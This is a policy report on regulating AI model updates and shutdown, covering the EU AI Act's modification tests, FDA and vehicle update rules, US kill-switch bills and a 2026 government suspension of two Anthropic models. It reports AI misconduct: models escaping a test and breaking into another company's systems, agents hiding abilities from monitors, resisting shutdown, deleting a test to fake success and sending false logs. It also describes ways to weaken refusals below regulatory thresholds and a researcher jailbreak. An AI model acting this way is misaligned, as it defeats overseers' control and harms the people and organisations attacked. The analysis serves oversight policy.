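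Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin to apply come under them only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A company that lawfully sold one unit before then can keep selling others of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design does not change. An explanatory note in the original Act treats a "significant change" as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, so the test in Article 3(23) will also decide whether the high-risk rules apply to many older systems. This gives companies a reason to release a system before the rules apply and then describe its later updates as maintenance.

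Article 3(23) shows what providers will have to control once the rules apply, but until then it cannot show whether they do. Authorities have not issued enough enforcement decisions on AI updates to indicate how strictly they will interpret the article.

### General-purpose models and the one-third test

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies build into their products. These models do not go through a conformity assessment, so there is no baseline for judging whether a change was foreseen. Schnurr notes the same difficulty for general-purpose systems such as chatbots.

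The European Commission addressed part of this problem in guidelines issued in 2025. According to its page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, they are not legally binding but reflect the interpretation that will guide enforcement. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models, including with fines, since August 2, 2026. Providers of models released before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

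Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, the long initial training that gives a model most of its abilities. Any later development of the model by its provider, before or after release, is part of the same lifecycle. On this approach, the version of o4-mini that OpenAI trained further in June 2025 and then withdrew was still the same model as the original.

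Because an update by the original provider does not create a new model, a provider can't shed its duties by giving each checkpoint a new name. But this also means that such an update doesn't automatically trigger a new assessment, however much it changes the model's behaviour. Whether anyone re-examines an updated model depends on the provider's continuing duties, which are heavier for the most powerful models.

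A different test applies when an outside company modifies the model. The guidelines treat that company as the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Crossing this threshold is an indication of a significant change in what the model can do or the risks it poses. The law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that the new provider's duties cover only the modification, so it would, for example, add details of new training data to the original documentation.

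Suppose a developer trained a model using 3×10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The line for an outside modifier is:

⅓ × 3×10²⁵ = 10²⁵ operations

(The Act also presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties. That the two figures match here is a coincidence of the example.)

Most companies fall far below this threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. If LeaseLens fine-tuned a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 million tokens of tenancy law, it would use about 6×10¹⁸ operations. Reaching the threshold would take about 1.7 million times as much training. Ordinary customers therefore don't become model providers under this test, which was presumably the intention.

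Suppose that outside companies make ten successive modifications, each using 3×10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the original computing power. Each is well below the threshold of 10²⁵ operations that would make a single modifier a provider, but together they use 3×10²⁵, three times the threshold. If a regulator added them up, the fourth modification would cross the threshold by bringing the total to 1.2×10²⁵.

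The one-third criterion is worded for a single modification and contains no instruction to add up a series. Read literally, it leaves all ten modifications below the threshold. Outsiders would then have done half of the model's total training, yet none of them would count as its provider. If each modifier compared its own work with the model it had received, rather than with the original, the share would shrink from 10% for the first modification to about 5% for the tenth.

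Since the criterion is only indicative, the Commission could reasonably treat ten steps planned by one company as one modification. It would have more trouble doing so if ten unconnected companies had each made a small change in good faith. A fairer rule might be to count all modifications made since the last full assessment, but then someone would have to keep track of them as the model passed from one company to the next.

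### Changes that stay below the line

Computing power is also an imperfect measure of how much a modification matters. Afdideh and colleagues cite an argument by Hacker and Holweg that the one-third test may miss techniques that substantially change a model's behaviour with very little computation. Knowledge editing, for example, alters specific facts or associations stored in the model's weights, and activation steering adjusts its internal signals while it is running. A company could use either technique to weaken a model's refusals and remain many orders of magnitude below the test's threshold.

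Some companies might choose such methods deliberately. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses the word "avoision" for conduct that complies with the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. It gives the example of seed producers who, when the EU began to regulate genetically modified organisms, used radiation and chemicals to produce crops with similar qualities that fell outside the rules. AI companies also have an incentive to stay technically within the law but outside its more heavily regulated categories, because doing so avoids both compliance costs and fines. The paper cites estimates that complying with the Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, or add up to 17% to development costs, while outright violations can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of global revenue.

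A company could try to keep an update from counting as a new system by splitting a large modification into small ones, using techniques that need little computing power, or writing its first assessment so broadly that almost nothing counts as unforeseen. It could also classify its system as not high-risk from the start, on the grounds that the system only performs a preparatory task. The Act permits this if the provider documents its reasoning, though an authority may later disagree.

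There is little evidence that companies behave this way. Yew and colleagues present the strategies they describe as hypotheses, supported largely by precedents from other fields, because the Act was too new for much documentation to exist. Many of the same choices also have innocent explanations. Engineers use cheap methods to save money, and they release small updates because those are easier to test and reverse. A regulator could seldom tell the motive from the update alone, which is a good reason to base the test on the effects of a change and not on the method.

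### Agents whose behaviour drifts

An AI agent, which plans and carries out tasks with tools such as email or a payment system, can change without anyone modifying it. It may accumulate memories, react to the results of earlier actions, or find a new way to combine its tools. *AI Agents under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) examines how the EU AI Act applies to such changes.

The Act has no separate category for agents, but its definition of an AI system includes systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Nannini and colleagues take this to cover learning from context and accumulating memory. Adaptation is therefore lawful in itself, but it can be hard to show that a particular adaptation falls within what the provider anticipated. If a recruitment agent has gradually begun to favour applicants from certain universities, its provider needs to be able to trace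 the change to establish when it began, what caused it and whether the original assessment allowed for it.

Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements. This is a legal analysis, not a court ruling. Low-risk agents may drift considerably without breaching the high-risk rules, and high-risk agents may adapt if their providers can trace the changes. The conclusion seems to follow from the structure of the law, because a provider can't demonstrate that a system remains within its limits without knowing what the system now does.

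They recommend that providers start by listing all of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. This resembles Luuk's proposal to govern what an AI system may do. The approach would miss some problems, because the recruitment agent could become biased while using the same email account and applicant database as before.

Schnurr raises a further problem for general-purpose agents. Under the Act, someone who changes a system's intended purpose to a high-risk one becomes the provider of a high-risk system, which presupposes that someone chose to make the change. An AI office assistant with access to a company's files might start comparing job applicants as part of a larger task, although nobody had deployed it for recruitment. Its effective purpose would have changed, but it is unclear who changed it.

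### The Act as a theory of identity

All these cases raise the old philosophical question of how much something can change and still be the same thing. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, argues that the AI Act contains an implicit answer. In this reading, the conformity assessment establishes what the system is, and monitoring checks that it remains that system. A substantial modification ends its legal identity, and the provider has to establish a new one.

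Ferrario makes this answer explicit using a theory of how human-made objects keep their identity. The theory uses three features of an AI system. Its function is what it is designed to do. Its trustworthiness profile is a set of commitments about how it should do that, for instance on accuracy, fairness and explanations. Its trustworthiness level is a combined measure of how well it meets those commitments at a given time. An AI system is the same system at two different times if its function, profile and level are the same at both.

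One of Ferrario's examples is a hospital system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. During an outbreak of respiratory disease, its provider retrains the model overnight for about a month. The provider also adds fairness constraints and a new type of explanation, while the hospital's engineers make further changes. The provider insists that the system is still the same, but many clinicians disagree, and some no longer trust it. Under Ferrario's test, the new constraints and explanations change the profile, so the original system no longer exists unless the provider had planned for such changes.

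This is useful because it forces a provider to write down what must stay constant, but it is less useful as a precise test. Taken literally, requiring an identical level would make a system new every time its accuracy changed by a tenth of a percentage point. The provider could avoid this by using a measure that ignores small changes, but then the important decision is which changes count as small. A combined measure can also hide a serious decline in one commitment behind an improvement in another. Ferrario presents the work as a conceptual aid, not a validated compliance procedure, which seems the right way to use it.

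Ferrario's other main claim is that the Act lacks a test for whether two systems are the same at one moment. Suppose airports are offered two facial recognition systems built on the same open-source models. They are equally accurate, but one is faster and much more expensive. Whether they count as the same system depends on whether speed is one of the commitments. The question also matters for safety evidence. The provider in the hospital example has licensed its system to twelve institutions. If the engineers at one of them have altered their copy, evidence that their copy is safe may be of little use in judging the other eleven. The same is true of a model that runs on two cloud platforms behind different safety classifiers.

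Ferrario recommends that providers describe intended purposes precisely enough to test, and report trustworthiness in a standard form so that outsiders can compare versions. For the hospital system, an assessor could check later versions against "assigns adult emergency patients to one of two priority levels", but "supports triage" would be too vague.

### When a legally minor change matters

An update can confuse a system's users even when the law still treats it as the same system. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) discusses cases in which an expert gives a system the same input as before, gets a different output and cannot work out why. Hatherley had earlier named this problem "update opacity".

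Users learn over time when to rely on a system. A nurse may notice that a triage system underestimates the risk to patients with asthma, and routinely correct for it. If an update removes the error and the nurse keeps correcting for it, the nurse will overestimate their risk. The new version could therefore be better by every measure in the conformity assessment and still lead to worse decisions for a while. The definition of a substantial modification would not necessarily require the provider to warn anyone.

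Ferrario and Hatherley propose thresholds for disclosure that sit below the legal threshold for reassessment. An update that left outputs nearly unchanged would go into a technical log. One that changed how users should interpret the outputs would lead to a notice to those users, in a form they could act on. They do not think announcing every change would solve the problem, because it would bury the important changes under trivial ones, and a clinician treating an emergency patient has no time to read release notes. Stopping updates would not help either, because the world would still change.

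This would work best for systems with a limited range of inputs and outputs. A hospital could run the same thousand patient records through both versions of a triage system and report which priorities had changed. It is harder to know what to compare with a chatbot, because people can ask it anything and the same version may give different answers to the same question. The maker of LeaseLens could still keep a set of standard questions about deposits and evictions and tell users when an update changed the substance of the answers.

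Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes a related trigger for US government agencies. An agency would have to follow a new public procedure when updating an AI system amounted to amending the rule that the system applies. If a new version of a benefits system began to reject people whom the old version would have accepted, the agency might have changed its policy without announcing it. An advantage of this trigger is that it depends on what happens to people rather than how engineers altered the software. To use it, an agency would have to keep the old version or good records of its decisions, so Caputo wants each system to have a dossier documenting its versions.

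### Change plans for medical devices

Regulators in other fields have dealt with changing software for longer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of AI-based medical devices submit a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will make and test each one, and assesses their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan together with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. A change outside the plan may need one.

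A plan for software that detects broken wrists in X-rays might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on images from new scanners, provided it still finds at least 95% of fractures in a fixed set of test images. The plan would not allow the manufacturer to extend the software to broken ankles. It sets the device's intended use, the permitted kinds of change and the test for accepting them in advance, but allows the weights to vary.

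The plan should require a test of each new model, not just approval of the training method. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026) found that repeating a training set-up and changing only the random seed produced a model below the required standard about one time in five. So a manufacturer could follow an approved method exactly and still produce a bad detector.

The plans may also lack important details in practice. Afdideh and colleagues cite audits of past and current FDA submissions that found a persistent lack of transparency and missing technical details. Outsiders would need those details to judge how reliable a model was and how it had changed. A legal framework for controlled change therefore doesn't show that a particular device is under control.

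The approach is hard to apply to a whole general-purpose model. The wrist detector has one task and a reasonably clear measure of success, but no one can list all the uses of a model that writes poems, repairs software and explains tenancy law. A plan could cover a few dangerous abilities, for example by requiring the developer to confirm after each update that the model still refuses to help with certain cyberattacks. A plan would suit a specific product better. LeaseLens could promise to accept a new model only if it answered a fixed set of tenancy questions at least as well as the old one, and otherwise to return to the old one. To keep that promise, LeaseLens would need its supplier to tell it about the change and continue offering the old model.

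### Version identifiers for vehicles

UN Regulation 156 covers cars and other vehicles whose manufacturers update their software after sale. Manufacturers must have an approved software update management system, a set of procedures for identifying, assessing, recording and securely delivering updates. Before releasing an update, the manufacturer must determine whether it affects anything covered by the vehicle's type approval, the official permission to sell that type of vehicle. If an over-the-air update fails, the vehicle must be able to return to the earlier version or enter a safe state.

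The regulation also provides for version identifiers called RXSWINs, where X stands for the number of the UN regulation concerned. For example, the software relevant to the steering rules in Regulation 79 has a separate identifier from the software for brakes. An inspector can read the identifier through a standard connection in the vehicle and compare it with the manufacturer's records. Those records list the software versions it covers and contain data for checking that nobody has altered them.

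A vehicle manufacturer has to change an RXSWIN only when a modification to the relevant software leads to an extension of the type approval or a new one. Several slightly different versions can therefore share an identifier, much as several versions of an AI model have shared a name in ChatGPT. The vehicle manufacturer, however, must keep a record that an authority can audit of what the identifier covered before and after each update.

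Under the FDA's plans, the manufacturer commits in advance to what may change and how well the updated system must perform. Regulation 156 instead fixes the update procedure and the system for identifying versions. The vehicle approach is easier to apply to a general-purpose model, because a regulator can require an accurate record of the model's versions without knowing everything it will be used for. It would also work for models that update frequently, since a computer can number and log checkpoints as fast as Cursor retrains Composer.

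Applying this approach to general-purpose AI would require two changes. First, a vehicle's identifiers refer to software that matters for established rules on steering, braking and so on. General-purpose AI has no comparable list, so a regulator would have to decide which components, besides the weights, need identifiers. Second, a single manufacturer holds a vehicle's approval, whereas the answer LeaseLens gives a tenant depends on several companies. Each company would have to record its own component and pass the identifier along with the response, so that someone investigating a bad answer months later could tell which combination of components produced it.

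## Shutdown laws and bills: what they would switch off and who would do it

UN Regulation 156 requires carmakers to plan for failed updates. However, no US law requires AI developers to keep a way to stop their models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Several proposals from the second half of 2026 would create such a duty, but none had become law by early December. They are therefore evidence of what legislators want, not of what a shutdown order would achieve.

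### From incident plans to a legal duty

The idea began as advice to companies. In *Deployment Corrections* (2023), O'Brien, Ee and Williams asked what a developer should do if a model turned out to be dangerous after release. Drawing on how cybersecurity teams handle incidents, they described how a developer could block certain users, limit how often people used the model, remove a feature, forbid some uses or withdraw the model entirely. They advised developers to put a permanent team in charge of these measures and to get business customers to accept them in advance.

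All this relies on the developer controlling access to the model, so O'Brien and colleagues excluded open-weight models.

A year later, in 2024, the California Legislature passed SB 1047, but the bill did not become law. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Before starting to train one, a developer would have needed the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown", which the bill defined as stopping the model's training and the operation of all copies and derivatives that the developer controlled.

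Derivatives included modified copies, so a developer could not have avoided a shutdown by releasing a slightly different checkpoint. The word "controlled" limited the duty to what a developer could do, but it also excluded every copy on somebody else's computer. SB 1047 would have partly made up for this by requiring companies that rented out large computing clusters to be able to cut off a customer's computing resources.

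Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53, the law he signed the following year, had no shutdown requirement.

### Whom the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House on July 23, 2026. The bill would give most of the work to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

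The bill covers companies that meet three tests. The company must operate a "covered technology" or a system that incorporates one. It must make that technology available to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar. It must also have earned, together with its affiliates, at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer the technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

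A covered technology is an AI system developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at prevailing US cloud computing prices. The bill does not specify the date of those prices, so an unchanged model could stop being covered if prices fall. For example, 40 million chip-hours would cost $120 million at $3 an hour but only $96 million at $2.40.

The Secretary would have to update these definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that, taking into account the burden on small businesses, what the technology can do and how its weights are made available. This flexibility is probably necessary in such a fast-moving field, but it would make the law's eventual reach depend heavily on who was Secretary.

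### What companies would have to be able to do

The bill would require each covered company to maintain the technical ability to stop inference (running the model to produce answers), cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the technology down. It does not explain how shutting the technology down differs from stopping inference. Unlike SB 1047, it does not mention training.

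The bill also sets out milder steps, such as slowing the service, reducing its computing power, disabling one ability, or moving an operation that depends on the AI system to a backup or an earlier version of the system. Most of the steps in the bill's "graduated deployment-corrections framework" closely resemble those of O'Brien and colleagues. However, the Secretary only has to consider requiring these steps. Unless the eventual rules went further, a company could comply without keeping any earlier version to go back to.

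The bill does not require a company to test its shutdown procedure in advance. The Secretary must check that a company has carried out an order, using audits or on-site inspections if necessary, but by then the emergency has already happened. A rule could require regular drills. Without them, a company might discover that its shutdown procedure did not work only when it needed to use it. The company might also avoid a penalty, because the bill excuses technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them.

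### What would trigger an order

The Secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Covered incidents include unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. They also include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, and an AI system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.

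The last kind is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The definition requires no minimum amount of harm. Read literally, it could include a programming agent that deletes a difficult test so that its code appears to work. An order must be proportionate to the incident, so the Secretary could hardly shut down a national service over one deleted test, but even a minor incident could give the Secretary some power over the company.

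By contrast, the bill does little about a dangerous model that has not yet done anything, because the government can issue an emergency order only after an incident has occurred. Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill for letting the government act when a system "poses a credible risk" of catastrophe, but in the text such a risk triggers only the graduated measures that the Secretary may require companies to be able to take.

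The sponsors justified the bill with two recent events, but neither clearly counts as a covered incident under it. In the first, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an op-ed on Lieu's website, describes them roaming the internet unchecked for four days. But the bill excludes events that occur during "structured testing". The Secretary would probably argue that the test ended when the models got out, and OpenAI might argue that it had not. The second event was the government's suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026, which the sponsors attribute to the models' hacking abilities, but an ability is a covered incident only if the model conceals it.

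After receiving an order, a company would have to preserve the weights and usage data, notify operators and users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and if the Secretary did not respond, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

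Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. Disobeying for 25 days could therefore cost $500 million, a full year's revenue for a company that only just met the revenue test. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for turning a system back on, so a company that had fixed the problem would still need the Secretary to agree.

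### A model updated every week

Suppose a developer trains a model with $90 million of computing power and then spends $500,000 a week on further training. If the Secretary adds up all the spending, the model becomes a covered technology with the 21st weekly update, when the total reaches $100.5 million. It never does if each update counts separately, and the bill doesn't specify which method to use.

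The wording favours adding up the computing power used for every update, because "developed utilizing" a certain amount of computing power naturally covers everything that went into a system. That would avoid the gap in the EU's one-third test, which can miss a long series of small modifications. But the Secretary would still have to decide whether to count computing power used for failed experiments or for generating training data.

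The revenue test raises a similar problem. A company must have earned its $500 million from "such technology" in the previous year, which could mean revenue from a single model or from the whole product line. The second reading makes much more sense, since the first would exempt the newest models. A model released in January, for example, has no revenue from the previous year. A short clause on successive versions would settle the matter.

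An order should generally still apply after an update. It covers an AI system, which the bill defines broadly enough to include software built around a model, so renaming the model would probably not defeat it. Preserving evidence would be harder. A company has 15 days to report an incident and must preserve weights only once it receives an order. In that time, a model updated weekly could have two new versions, and a service updated every five hours, like Cursor's Composer, could have 72. By the time the Secretary acted, the company might have deleted the version that caused the incident without intending to destroy evidence.

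### A model inside another company's product

LeaseLens, the invented legal app, operates a system that incorporates a large developer's model and offers it to tenants. LeaseLens earns far less than $500 million, so the bill would not cover it. If the developer were ordered to stop inference, LeaseLens would stop working too. The developer would have to notify affected operators where practicable, but it may know only the reseller that sells LeaseLens access.

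If a cloud company runs its own copy of the model, an order to the developer may not be enough. The bill requires each covered company to be able to stop a covered technology "of such covered entity", but does not specify whether a copy in someone else's data centre still belongs to the developer. The cloud company might itself be large enough to be covered. The Secretary would be safest sending an order to both companies, but would first need to know that both copies exist.

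A large software company might also be covered because it built a product on someone else's model. It could shut down the product but not the model, and shutting down the product would be enough only if the fault lay in the product's tools or instructions.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder case. A mid-sized company licenses a developer's closed weights, fine-tunes them for commercial cyber operations, and runs the resulting agent in rented data centre space. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations and sends its operator false logs. The developer has no technical control over this copy, so ordering the developer to shut it down would not stop it. The mid-sized company does control it, but would fall outside the AI Kill Switch Act if it earned less than $500 million from the technology. SB 1047's duty on computing clusters might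 have helped, depending on the size of the cluster.

### An open-weight model

A developer that only publishes weights for others to download may not be covered. It doesn't necessarily operate the model for anyone, it is unclear whether a download counts as a "similar mechanism" to a hosted service, and developers rarely earn $500 million by giving a model away.

Suppose instead that the developer also runs a paid service based on the same weights, large enough to be covered. The developer can close the service but not the downloaded copies. If the duty to be able to "shut down such technology" includes those copies, no covered company can lawfully release open weights, because none could shut the copies down. If the duty is limited to copies that the developer runs, the developer can comply fully while the downloaded copies remain available.

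SB 1047 chose the second answer by referring to models that the developer controlled. The AI Kill Switch Act leaves the choice to the Secretary, who must consider how weights are made available when updating the definitions. Its sponsors seem to have had closed models in mind. *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, gives hacking by "advanced closed-weight models" as the reason for urgency. Focusing on closed models is reasonable as a first step, since the most capable models are closed. But legislators should not let a definition prohibit open-weight releases unless they have decided to prohibit them.

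### California tries again

On September 18, 2026, almost two years after the veto, Newsom ordered state agencies to reconsider a kill switch. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, describes the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked the Government Operations Agency for recommendations by November 16 on whether several changes to the law were feasible and likely to work. One of these changes was a kill switch for frontier models, with an independent verification organisation regularly checking its effectiveness. The order did not itself require anyone to build a switch.

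California published its AI safety recommendations on November 18. They would require companies to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

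Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that the shutdown power would apply when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong. Developers of large AI systems would have to show that they can shut them down. They would also have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours, instead of the 15 days allowed under current California law and the federal bill. For a model that changes every week, the shorter deadline would make it much more likely that the version involved still exists when the incident is reported.

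Requiring a demonstration is a clear improvement on the federal bill, but it depends on the quality of the auditors who watch it. The recommendations would have California license auditors and consider assigning them to companies, instead of letting companies choose their own. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. There will also be a wait, because Newsom's order gives the agency until May 1, 2027 just to publish the criteria for becoming an independent verification organisation.

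Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January 2027, has promised to move quickly on legislation. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reported that Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, praised the report's detailed guidance on emergency shutdown powers. A future bill would still have to turn that guidance into definitions, whose effect can depend heavily on a single word, as SB 1047 shows.

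### Who decides, and who loses the service

Not all critics of kill switch laws oppose shutdown itself. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argue that it is dangerously unclear who would operate the switches, what they would shut off, and when doing so would be justified.

The AI Kill Switch Act is clearest about who would act, since it names an official who may give the order and the companies that must obey. Its list of incidents partly specifies when an order could be given, though "loss of control" can be interpreted very broadly. The Act is least clear about what would be shut off. A "covered technology" could be one checkpoint, every version of a model, or a whole product with millions of users, which are very different things to turn off.

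*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) argues that, to choose the right intervention, an official would need to know where an incident was coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, and who had technical control of that measure. Blocking one customer's account might be enough to stop a criminal using a commercial model. An agent that had escaped without its operator noticing might require several companies to act together. The federal bill covers the first case fairly well, because it would require companies to be able to suspend a single account, but it has no procedure for coordinating companies in the second.

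Shutting down a widely used model could also do serious harm. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised the concern that businesses might lose a service they relied on. A tenant can probably wait a week to use LeaseLens, but a hospital that uses the same model to check prescriptions may not be able to. The bill requires the Secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rules on what companies must be able to do. It does not repeat this requirement for emergency orders, which need only be proportionate to "the nature and immediacy" of the incident. SB 1047 was better on this point because it required developers to consider such disruption whenever they carried out a shutdown.

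The sponsors reply that the response would be graduated, starting with a slowdown and ending with a full shutdown only if necessary. This would be more convincing if the bill made the milder steps compulsory. A company that has built only an off switch cannot slow the service or restore an earlier version, so a proportionate order may not be possible.

Supporters have a stronger argument when they compare the bill with the present situation, in which the government has already shown that it will suspend a model by whatever legal means it can find. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises an argument by Alan Rozenshtein that the United States has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for using it. A statute with listed triggers, an appeal and a report to Congress would be an improvement, even with vague definitions. Mark Beall,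 president of the AI Policy Network, also argues that reliable controls would help companies sell AI for riskier work, since "brakes are the reason cars go fast". That is plausible for customers who can see evidence that the controls work.

Some people doubt that a shutdown switch in one country would achieve much. The UK government rejected calls for one in September 2026. The headline of Hale (2026), *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, comes from the argument that Britain would remain exposed to systems built in the United States. This objection applies less to an American law, because so many leading developers are American. But Colgan and colleagues warn that even US authorities could not quickly and lawfully cut the power to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. They think current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and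 neglect how to stop it.

Other bills in Congress would let the government intervene before an incident. In November 2026, three members of the House released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which includes emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that the outline doesn't specify what evidence would meet that standard. Representative Lori Trahan has also revised the FRONTIER Act. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), that bill entered the House on the same day as the AI Kill Switch Act. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reported that the SAFE AI Act, the FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would all let a new regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models. Schiff's bill would also require approval before an advanced model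 is released.

### Kill functions in financial trading

Financial regulators already require something similar. Since January 2018, EU rules have required investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every trading venue they use. The firm must be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, was responsible for each order. Its compliance staff must have access to the function or be in constant contact with someone who does.

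This works because an exchange has a list of unexecuted orders, and cancelling one prevents the trade. AI companies have no such list of everything their agents have started. If a developer stops inference, an agent can't take another step, but the emails it has sent and the accounts it has opened remain. The trading rule doesn't undo completed trades either, but the firm at least knows what it has bought.

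Knight Capital, a large American stock trading firm, showed in 2012 what can happen without a prepared way to stop. A 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes the events. Knight was updating the software that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. In late July, a technician copied the new code to seven of Knight's eight servers and missed the last. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check.

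The eighth server still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. The new code reused a signal that had once activated it. When the market opened on August 1, orders carrying that signal reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which kept sending small orders because it could no longer detect when a customer's order had been filled.

While trying to process 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, involving over 397 million shares of 154 stocks. It ended up holding about $3.5 billion of stocks it did not want and owing about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million.

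Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to any automatic control that would stop trading. US rules already required brokers to have controls that blocked orders beyond set financial limits. The SEC found that Knight's controls were inadequate and fined the firm $12 million.

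Knight's staff had no written plan for such an incident and tried to fix the problem while the system was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which made things worse because those servers then started running Power Peg too. In effect, Knight had rolled back to an earlier version that was safe only as long as nobody sent it the new signal. An AI company could make the same mistake by restoring an old checkpoint and connecting it to tools, instructions and memories that had changed since anyone last tested it. If the Secretary of Homeland Security requires companies to be able to return to an earlier version, the rule should also require them to test that version with the rest of the current system.

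## Case reports: disputes over switching off or altering a deployed model

Six weeks before the AI Kill Switch Act reached Congress, the US government used an export law to get two AI models from one developer switched off. Earlier that year, the Pentagon had moved to exclude the same developer from its supply chain, partly because it feared the company could switch off a model the military was using. The two disputes show in unusual detail who can stop or change an AI model after release.

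Both cases involve Anthropic, which limits what we can learn from them. A single case can prove that it is possible to withdraw a popular model within hours, but not that a less organised or less willing company would manage the same. Anthropic was also on bad terms with the government for most of 2026, so its treatment may not be typical. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own announcements and sworn statements, because the government published very little about the June order. Nobody in either case had to stop a stolen copy or a model that was resisting shutdown.

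### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both were built on one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including safety classifiers that blocked many requests about hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners, who used it to defend computer systems.

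At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter ordered it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Its other models remained available.

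Access returned in stages. On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the group at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day for users worldwide, but only on Anthropic's own services. The public had been without it for nearly three weeks, after having access for just three days. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud platforms had to wait longer, though Anthropic promised to restore their access "as quickly as possible".

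### What the two sides say happened

Nobody disputes that the order followed a report about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The government and Anthropic disagree about how dangerous this was and whether Anthropic had a fair chance to deal with it.

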